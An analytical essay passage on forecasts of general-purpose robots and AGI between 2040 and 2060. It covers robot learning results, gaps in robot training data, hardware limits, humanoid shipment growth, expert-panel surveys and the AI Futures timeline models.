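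Progress on these weaknesses would make the second-wave forecast less likely. AI that became good at finding theories within the next few years would probably find this one in the 2030s, and the machines would arrive too early to fit the forecast. A second wave in the 2050s requires present methods to fall short at both original research and ordinary jobs for more than a decade.

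## What physical work demands of a machine

Ordinary jobs include physical ones, such as cleaning hotel rooms. A cleaner has to see which towels a guest has used, and whether the slip of paper on the desk is rubbish or a train ticket. Tucking in a sheet depends on touch, because the cleaner can't see their hand under the mattress. The same hand must also grip a limp pillowcase, a wet glass and the trigger of a spray bottle. Cleaners also kneel, reach behind toilets and push loaded trolleys through heavy doors.

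Cleaning a guest room takes some planning, since limescale remover needs time to work and the cleaner can strip the bed while waiting. Problems also come up, such as a leaking bottle, a torn sheet, or a guest who comes back early with a toddler. A robot would have to handle all this without hurting the child, in rooms that all differ slightly.

### How robots learn to move

Many of the most capable robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. They started with a model that already connected pictures and words, then trained it on recordings of robots at work. Training adjusts the weights to increase

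log π(a | o, c)

where a is the movement the robot made next in the recording, o is what its cameras and joints had just registered, c is the instruction, and π is the probability the model gives to that movement. On most of the company's robots, a covers one second in 50 small steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, then looks again and makes a new prediction.

Many of the recordings come from people operating the robots by remote control. Others show earlier models' own attempts, including failures, or people doing chores while wearing cameras. Failures could teach the model bad habits, so Ai and colleagues label recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They then prompt the trained model for a fast performance of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry test, the model kept improving as they added poorer recordings, whereas a version without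 the labels could get worse. A second network, a world model, generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later for the robot to aim for. With V-JEPA 2, an engineer had to supply such pictures.

Developers also use simulation, which is inexpensive and damages no equipment. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that simulation works well for walking, flying and even backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. He explains that grasping depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

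### Results in unfamiliar places

The 2026 test closest to hotel work took place in 30 homes new to the robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots from the Californian company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds there. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Гуманоидный робот впервые заходит в незнакомый дом и сразу начинает работать* (Jin, 2026) notes that the robots' model, Helix 2.5, had no prior training on those rooms or objects.

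General-purpose language models can now control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra model controlled eight robot setups, from single arms to a humanoid. It received written information about each robot, and sometimes advice on where to grasp, but no demonstrations.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a contest of 100 simulated chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The team trained one vision-language-action model on about 1,950 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations and assigned some of the chores to Astra.

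| Test | Model in control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes | Helix 2.5 | 56% |
| New tasks, or known tasks on a new robot | π0.7 | mostly 60–80% |
| Folding a shirt on a robot with no folding data | π0.7 | 80% |
| 100 simulated chores | Larchenko and colleagues' entry | 27% |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Astra | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | Astra | 2 of 4 |
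| Finding the way around and searching | Astra | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | Astra | 0 of 11 |

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, so new ones cost it something, but it doesn't collapse. The shirt-folding result also says something about hardware. Ten people with an average of 375 hours' practice at remote control tried the same task on the same robot, which was new to them as well, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. Almost any of them could presumably fold a shirt by hand every time, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in the arms and grippers, or in working through them.

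Speed is a bigger problem for Astra than for π0.7. When Astra controlled the humanoid, moving one object took over an hour, and about 90% of that time was deliberation. If deliberation were 100 times faster, a one-hour trial would take about six and a half minutes, which is still far too slow for a hotel.

Combining a slow model with a fast one may work better than using either alone. In one simulated test, π0.5, the older and faster model, succeeded 7% of the time alone, and Astra succeeded 16% of the time. When Astra had studied demonstrations and checked π0.5's movements before the robot made them, the pair succeeded 54% of the time.

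The same researchers put Astra in charge of a robot in a simulated flat where time kept passing while it thought. While moving a book off a desk, it pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. It left a fridge open for nearly eight minutes. It also correctly decided to turn off the stove under an egg, but took so long that the egg burned. Astra usually knew what the task was, but these mistakes would be unacceptable in a hotel cleaner. Faster chips would have prevented the burned egg. The other two mistakes look more like failures of attention, and it is unclear whether more training would fix them.

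### The 100,000-year data gap

The Robot Report names Elon Musk and Jensen Huang among the executives who expect the approach behind chatbots to give humanoid robots a wide range of skills within a few years. Goldberg replies that robots lack the data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at all the data used to train a large language and vision model. When he wrote, the largest reported set of robot recordings was about one year long and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

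Goldberg uses this figure to argue for a different way of collecting data, not as a forecast. The figure is based on the assumptions that collection never speeds up, that robots need as much data as language models, and that only recordings with motor commands count.

Data collection will almost certainly speed up. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years, or around 2042. Working robots could reach that total sooner. Manufacturers shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If each recorded 2,000 hours of varied work a year, they would produce nearly 8,700 years of data annually and reach the total in under 12 years. But robots need this data to become useful, and no one will give them varied work until they are.

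The size of the gap also depends on the unit used to measure it. LeCun calculates that the internet's public text contains as many bytes as about 16,000 hours of human sight. One year of continuous robot recordings, or 8,760 hours, would be about half as much data if the cameras capture as much as an eye does. Neither hours nor bytes measure what a robot can learn from a recording, so the figure of 100,000 years is much less reliable than it seems.

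Figure's full Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of the household trials, while a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. These results are evidence against Goldberg's view that video of people would not help much soon. He argued that software cannot recover precise finger movements from it.

His own remedy is to put robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and let them collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. Its robots then learned to stack parcels, which takes quite different skills, but they would need many more such steps to work in a hotel.

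A new theory could help most with the shortage of data. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years and in that time has learned to handle almost anything. A robot that learned as efficiently might need less experience than Ambi's machines have already recorded, though that experience would have to be far more varied. But Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots without such a theory. If that takes until the 2040s, a lack of data will have caused the delay.

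### Whether robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and now makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks most humanoid robot companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because people had already learned to record them well. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

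The hairless skin of human hands has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she failed to pick up a fallen match and took about four times as long.

She did light the match, though, and she had learned how before she lost her sense of touch. A commenter on the essay points out that a machine trained without touch from the start might learn to use other signals. Brooks answers that he objects only to learning from ordinary video alone. He also notes that people can pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into, where a camera outside the bag is no help. Cleaners also rely on touch when they reach under a mattress.

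Astra's tests give some support to both. With one arm, it failed to put a flower in a vase because the gripper's camera had no view of the opening. With two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then put the flower in. Moving a camera to get a better view can therefore replace touch in some tasks. But Astra never managed to insert a plug, a task in which contact and alignment matter most.

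Some laboratories are already following Brooks's advice. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a device that holds a robot hand with touch sensors next to a person's hand, so the person can guide the robot hand through a task while it records what it touches. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that the home robot NEO, from the company 1X, has hands with touch sensors and force control, and thinks that reliable autonomy is now the missing piece.

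Better sensors and recordings made with them may be enough. Brooks also suspects that researchers are teaching robots the wrong thing, and this part of his argument fits the second-wave view better. Most robots learn to choose their next movement based on what they sense now. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. If robots can't learn to do that from better data, they will need a new way to learn.

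### Falls, mistakes and cost

Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from any full-sized walking robot. Walking robots balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and if they fall, that energy goes into whatever the legs hit. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight and the energy by about as much. A commenter who appears to work for the robot maker Agility Robotics called a two-year plan for a humanoid that can safely work beside people in industry "conservative", which would mean autumn 2027. Brooks was unconvinced. Wheels would remove much of this danger without any theory of the brain, and a hotel with lifts hardly needs a robot that walks.

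Reliability can be measured by how often a robot needs help. Suppose it cleans 12 rooms per shift, each room involves ten tasks, and a remote worker needs five minutes to fix each failure:

| Success per task | Calls for help per shift | Remote worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 53 | 4.4 hours |
| 80% | 24 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 12 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 1.2 | 6 minutes |

One worker could barely supervise two robots at 56% but could in principle supervise dozens at 99%, so a robot can be profitable well before it is perfect. Ambi's machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people handle the drops.

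Failures also have to be harmless. A robot can pick up a towel it drops, but it can't undo breaking a guest's laptop. In Astra's tests, safety stops often ended trials because the gripper had touched the table or a joint had hit something. One robot's hand overheated, as did another's torso. More data would reduce the mistakes, but the overheating is a hardware problem.

Battery life matters less than it used to. In January 2026 Brooks complained that humanoids ran for minutes rather than hours. According to the maker's figures in Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*, NEO has an 842 watt-hour battery and runs for about four hours, so one recharge would get it through a shift. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and can lift about 8 with one arm, which is enough for towels. Brooks doubts that light robots can support an old person getting out of bed, which a general work bot would have to do.

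The purchase price is also less of an obstacle than it looks. NEO costs about $20,000, which would come to $3.33 an hour if it worked 2,000 hours a year for three years. But Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it, so the customer must also pay for that person's time, directly or indirectly. The operator's work also produces the recordings that Goldberg says are missing.

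Robot prices probably won't fall the way computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's view that machines which lift real loads might fall to a quarter of their current price at best, because they can't shrink much and still do the work. That would still bring NEO down to $5,000. Repairs could matter more than the purchase price, since even a cheap robot is expensive to own if its elbow motor wears out every week.

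Most of these obstacles would remain after a breakthrough in brain theory. A better learning algorithm would reduce the need for data and might prevent many mistakes, but robots would still need fingers, skin and durable motors. The same obstacles could delay general work bots until the 2050s even if no new theory were needed.

### Robots in use and the growth needed

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are shipping. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC, up 432% in a year. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global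 humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also uses IDC's figures but gives China a lower share.

Humanoid robot shipments kept growing in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Most of the increase came from shops, theme parks and public venues. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, sees factories buying more too. But a robot's ability to greet visitors at a theme park is poor evidence that it can do physical work such as cleaning.

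If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids this year. Earlier years add relatively few, so the world might have 70,000 at the end of December. To reach 100 million by the end of 2055, the stock would have to grow by a factor of about 1,430 in 29 years:

(100,000,000 / 70,000)^(1/29) ≈ 1.285

The number of robots would have to grow by 28.5% a year. The starting number is uncertain, but it has little effect on this rate, which would be 31% starting from 38,000 robots and 27% starting from 100,000. If each robot lasted five years, factories would have to make about 31 million in 2055, roughly a third of the number of motor vehicles the world makes now.

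Growth of 28.5% a year is high for machinery but has precedents. Brooks calculates that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls very high for a complex technology. Keeping up such a rate for 29 years would be much harder.

The count will have to start again if today's humanoids turn out to be useless for general work. For that case, the next table assumes that 10,000 useful general work bots exist at the end of the starting year.

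| First 10,000 useful robots | Yearly growth needed for 100 million by the end of 2055 |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 45% |
| 2040 | 85% |
| 2045 | 151% |
| 2050 | 531% |

A second wave that produced its first useful robots in 2050 would therefore not produce 100 million of them by 2055. The forecast's fourth condition is much easier to meet because it requires only regular paid use by 2059, which tens of thousands of machines could provide.

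In 2025, banks forecast even larger numbers, with Morgan Stanley projecting more than a billion humanoids by 2050 and Bank of America three billion by 2060. Reaching these totals from 70,000 would require growth of about 49% and 37% a year, respectively. Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money and when investors trade their shares, so they benefit from enthusiasm about robots. Their figures are better read as estimates of how large the market could become if the robots worked than as evidence that they will.

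### From a demonstration to an economy run by machines

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says people forecast badly because they confuse stages that move at different speeds. In his experience, a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then usually needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of widespread use.

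His main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and people still help them remotely when they get stuck.

On this schedule, a brain theory found in 2042 would lead to a solid demonstration between 2052 and 2062, and the second-wave forecast would probably fail. It could still come true if the theory's long early stage has already begun, or if AI speeds up the research.

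Brooks has made dated predictions about robots since 2018. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030. Although he is one of the field's best-known sceptics, he hopes they will arrive by 2040, and that hope doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. He predicts that an affordable robot that can find its way around almost any American home will come no earlier than 2035, and that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. Most of his predictions have held up, but many give only the earliest year something could happen, so a later arrival doesn't prove them wrong.

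In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discuss self-sufficient AI, a much harder milestone. Cotra defines it as AI that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. It would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on, and repair the robots that work in them. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

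The disagreement is mostly about whether robots are held back by their AI or their hardware. Cotra thinks AI is the main problem. Factories already make tens of thousands of robot bodies a year, so better AI would have plenty of machines to control. She expects AI to learn the remaining skills through general-purpose robotics, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time by training on very broad data.

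Lee thinks hands, durability and repairs will hold robots back for longer. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but still haven't. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype with all of a person's abilities and at least 100 million affordable copies. He also expects companies to keep combining cheap specialised machines with people who do the last 1% of the work, such as carrying parts to a machine bolted to the floor.

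Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. This year's shipments are such a rise, but he also wants to see low prices and easy repairs, which shipment counts don't measure.

If Cotra is right about brains, a new theory could spread unusually fast. Companies might have sold millions of robots for simple jobs in shops and warehouses by the late 2040s, and those robots could get a better learning algorithm through a software update. Hotels could then have capable robot cleaners within a few years of the discovery. If Lee is right, the update wouldn't be enough, because the robots' hands still couldn't do tasks such as making a bed.

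## What surveys, panels and models say about 2040 to 2060

Cotra and Lee each gave a personal estimate, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects estimates from hundreds of people. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and sends them new questions roughly once a month. Members of the public also answer, as do superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events.

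### The panel's dates for AGI

The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a demanding version of the desk-work threshold, and it excludes physical work such as fitting pipes.

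The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It would be easy to take 2050 for the panel's median year, but that date ignores the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 corrects for this:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
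|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the median year is around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their conditional median was 2047.

Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 72% and 25%, so the true median is 25%. To get that figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's answers first and then find the median.

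With that caution, and assuming the chance rises steadily between the dates in the table, the panel gives AGI about a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, a 30% chance of arriving from 2041 to 2059, and a 48% chance of arriving later or never. The 30% covers every way AGI could arrive in those years, including slow progress with present methods. The forecast also doesn't have much of a second hump, as the overall chance rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year until 2039, 1.8 in the 2040s and 1.3 from 2051 to 2065.

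The question also depends on people agreeing that a system is AGI. Greg Brockman and Gary Marcus already disagree about whether today's models qualify. A strict panel could take years to accept a system that met the definition, so the capability could arrive earlier than these dates suggest.

Some of the panel's other answers suggest larger changes before 2040. Experts rated AI's likely impact on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI will be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of level 10. The total of 35% is well above the 22% chance of AGI by then. The answers are compatible if AI can transform society while failing at some kinds of desk work. Part of the gap may also arise because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, while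 the AGI figures are medians.

### A question about votes

The results of LEAP's first survey were misinterpreted more seriously. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the chance of rapid progress.

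The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the probability a forecaster gives a scenario can differ from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and nobody to choose it if it doesn't. They would answer 54%. Another forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 54% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer.

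The institute corrected its report's wording but said the error did not affect the main findings. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly. The 2026 question about AGI is worded that way, so the same criticism does not apply to the 80% figure.

The choice of scenarios was also a problem, because even the slow one had AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less could only choose it as the nearest match.

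### Forecasts of physical work

The AGI question leaves out physical work, so it can't be used to date the arrival of general work bots. Most forecasts that include physical work stop well before the 2050s. The Ethics in AI Institute's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* reports a survey in which AI experts in Britain and Japan expected that within ten years machines could take over an average of 39% of the time people spend on housework and other unpaid work. They considered grocery shopping the easiest to automate and childcare the hardest. Shopping is a poor guide to machines' physical ability, because ordering online can save most of the time while a person still packs and delivers the food.

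Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* collects forecasts of employment in manual jobs up to 2035. One of its professional forecasters regards humanoid robots as experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy and have poor perception and dexterity. Another notes that eliminating seven million jobs would take a great many robots. If each robot replaced one worker, it would take 130 years at this year's expected shipments of about 54,000, though production is growing fast.

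The market research firm Berg Insight expects companies to ship 26 million humanoid robots in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). To reach that figure, shipments would have to grow by about 55% a year for 14 years. If each robot lasted five years, about 65 million would be in use at the end of 2040. That would be many times the number required by 2059 under the second-wave forecast, but the robots would count only if they could do general work, and a sales forecast is little evidence that they could.

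### Ord, Kokotajlo and the long tail

An individual's timeline avoids the problem of combining medians from different people. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, who analysed the Lindy rule, gives 2038 as his median year for transformative AI. By this he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He is 80% confident that it will arrive in 3 to 100 years, between about 2029 and 2126.

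A smooth curve through those points puts roughly 15% to 20% of his probability between 2041 and 2059. His median is before 2040, but at least a quarter of his probability lies after 2059.

Ord thinks everyone should have a broad distribution over AI timelines, because well-informed people disagree and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are mistaken. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) supports him on how wide the uncertainty is. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

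Ord's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who is known for expecting AGI soon. In the distribution Ord reproduces, the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 24% chance to dates after January 2037 and a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

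Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, partly because of new models and partly because his group changed how it makes forecasts.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train something like a human brain. She called her reference points "biological anchors". The lowest was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Between these extremes, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, using what researchers then knew about how much data larger networks need.

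She weighted each estimate, which produced a spread of possible requirements. She then projected chip prices, companies' budgets and improvements in algorithms to forecast the year in which companies could afford enough effective compute to meet the requirement. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The median forecast was about 2050.

The calculation is easy to follow with round numbers. Suppose that in 2020 the largest training run was 10¹¹ times too small, and let g be the yearly growth in effective compute. The number of years needed to close the gap is

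11 / log₁₀(g)

The same view of the brain can give a date of 2050 or 2030, depending on the yearly growth factor, g. If g is 2.3, closing the gap takes about 30 years. With the twelvefold yearly growth in 80,000 Hours' article, it takes about ten.

This approach's clearest error was underestimating growth. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but by 80,000 Hours' figures, they have halved it about every eight months. Tom Davidson's related model, which also included AI's help with research, originally gave 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures his model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

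The compute requirement remains uncertain. If effective compute grows twelvefold each year, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the forecast date by less than three years. If effective compute only doubles each year after 2030, the delay is about ten years. In that case, the method can give dates in the 2040s even though it assumes that no new theory is needed.

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before Cotra did. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes this record as surprisingly good. That may well be fair to Kurzweil and Legg, but Moravec used the same kind of reasoning and moved his date by 30 years in little more than a decade.

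### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on what models can already do, not on the brain. Its model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI. The model also allows for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's own contribution to research, and the possibility that longer tasks become easier to master.

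The model's first stage covers coding. The next estimates how long AI takes to match the best researchers' "research taste", their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that matched them would be a superhuman AI researcher, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last stage covers how quickly these AI researchers could improve AI further with a limited number of chips for experiments.

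METR's time horizons leave a gap at the start of this chain, because nobody knows what length of task an automated coder must handle. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the method based on programmers' speed is

months to an automated coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

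where U is how many times faster AI makes programmers now, A is the figure for an automated coder, and D is the number of months in which U − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo sets U at 2, A at 20 and D at 5. This gives 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

U is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought it was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees put their own at about fourfold. With A kept at 20, the formula gives these dates:

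| Doubling time of U − 1 | Present speed-up of 2 | Present speed-up of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| 12 months | Late 2030 | Early 2033 |
| 24 months | Early 2035 | Late 2039 |

Even with a weak speed-up today and a doubling time nearly five times Kokotajlo's, the formula puts the automated coder before 2040. But it assumes that U can keep growing. If one-tenth of a programmer's job always remained beyond AI, the speed-up could never exceed ten, let alone reach 20. Someone who thinks continual learning needs a new theory could therefore accept every measurement so far and still reject the table's projections.

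The full August forecasts had wide ranges. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2029 and January 2050, and Eli Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. All these forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays from laws or deliberate pauses.

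### The November forecasts

The group moved its dates again three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The LEAP panel defines AGI in a similar way but gives it only about a 20% chance of arriving before 2040.

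The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The group estimates that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In the August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The group looked for the cause of the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Several simpler extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the full model's simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Most of these results depend on evidence from Anthropic, including staff members' estimates of their own speed-up, so they are not fully independent of one another. METR's estimate was also very uncertain. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, most of the group's dates are too early.

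The group's forecasts also change quickly. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this to faster growth in time horizons and to the quality of a new Anthropic model, which led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. Earlier in 2025, the group had pushed back its model's date for full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because it had improved the model.

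It is reasonable to revise a forecast often as new evidence arrives, but a model whose results move this much in a year cannot give a precise forecast for 2050. Its late dates come largely from its makers' doubts about it. In December 2025, Lifland's 90th percentile for the automated coder was 2085, after he had shifted the model's result later to allow for mistakes and data shortages. He has no particular reason to expect a breakthrough in 2085.

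### Errors in both directions

The best-known failed AI forecasts expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast, which he reprinted in 1965, is more than 40 years overdue. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five prominent predictions and lists four as failures, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true.

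*AI 2027* also forecast faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, the group estimated 70% to 90%.

Surveys have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

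The most striking error was in mathematics. In LEAP's survey of August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less by 2040. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey, and Alpöge and Claude followed in November 2026 with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified.

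This result alone does not prove that the experts forecast badly, because an event with a 10% chance should sometimes happen. But it fits a pattern of experts underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, compared forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

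In another of Todd's examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July. Faster progress since 2024 could explain most of these errors, so they are less independent than they look. Todd says his own early forecasts were too low partly because he expected progress to slow to its earlier rate.

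The panel seems to have made the same assumption in the spring. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, which would mean that the length of task models can complete, or their horizon, doubles only about once every two years. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours. From there, models would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at METR's slower historical rate of one doubling every seven months.

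### What a forecast of the 2050s is worth

We can't judge how well people can predict 2055 from how well they forecast a year or two ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when experts predicted political events about five years ahead, they did little better than chance. Later, Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

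Tetlock and colleagues chose those subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. AI changes faster. Forecasters get frequent feedback on AI benchmarks and revenue, but no one has yet seen a second wave or a general work bot, so there is no record of how often such things happen. A forecaster's understanding of next year's models is therefore only weak evidence that they know how long it will take to find a missing theory.

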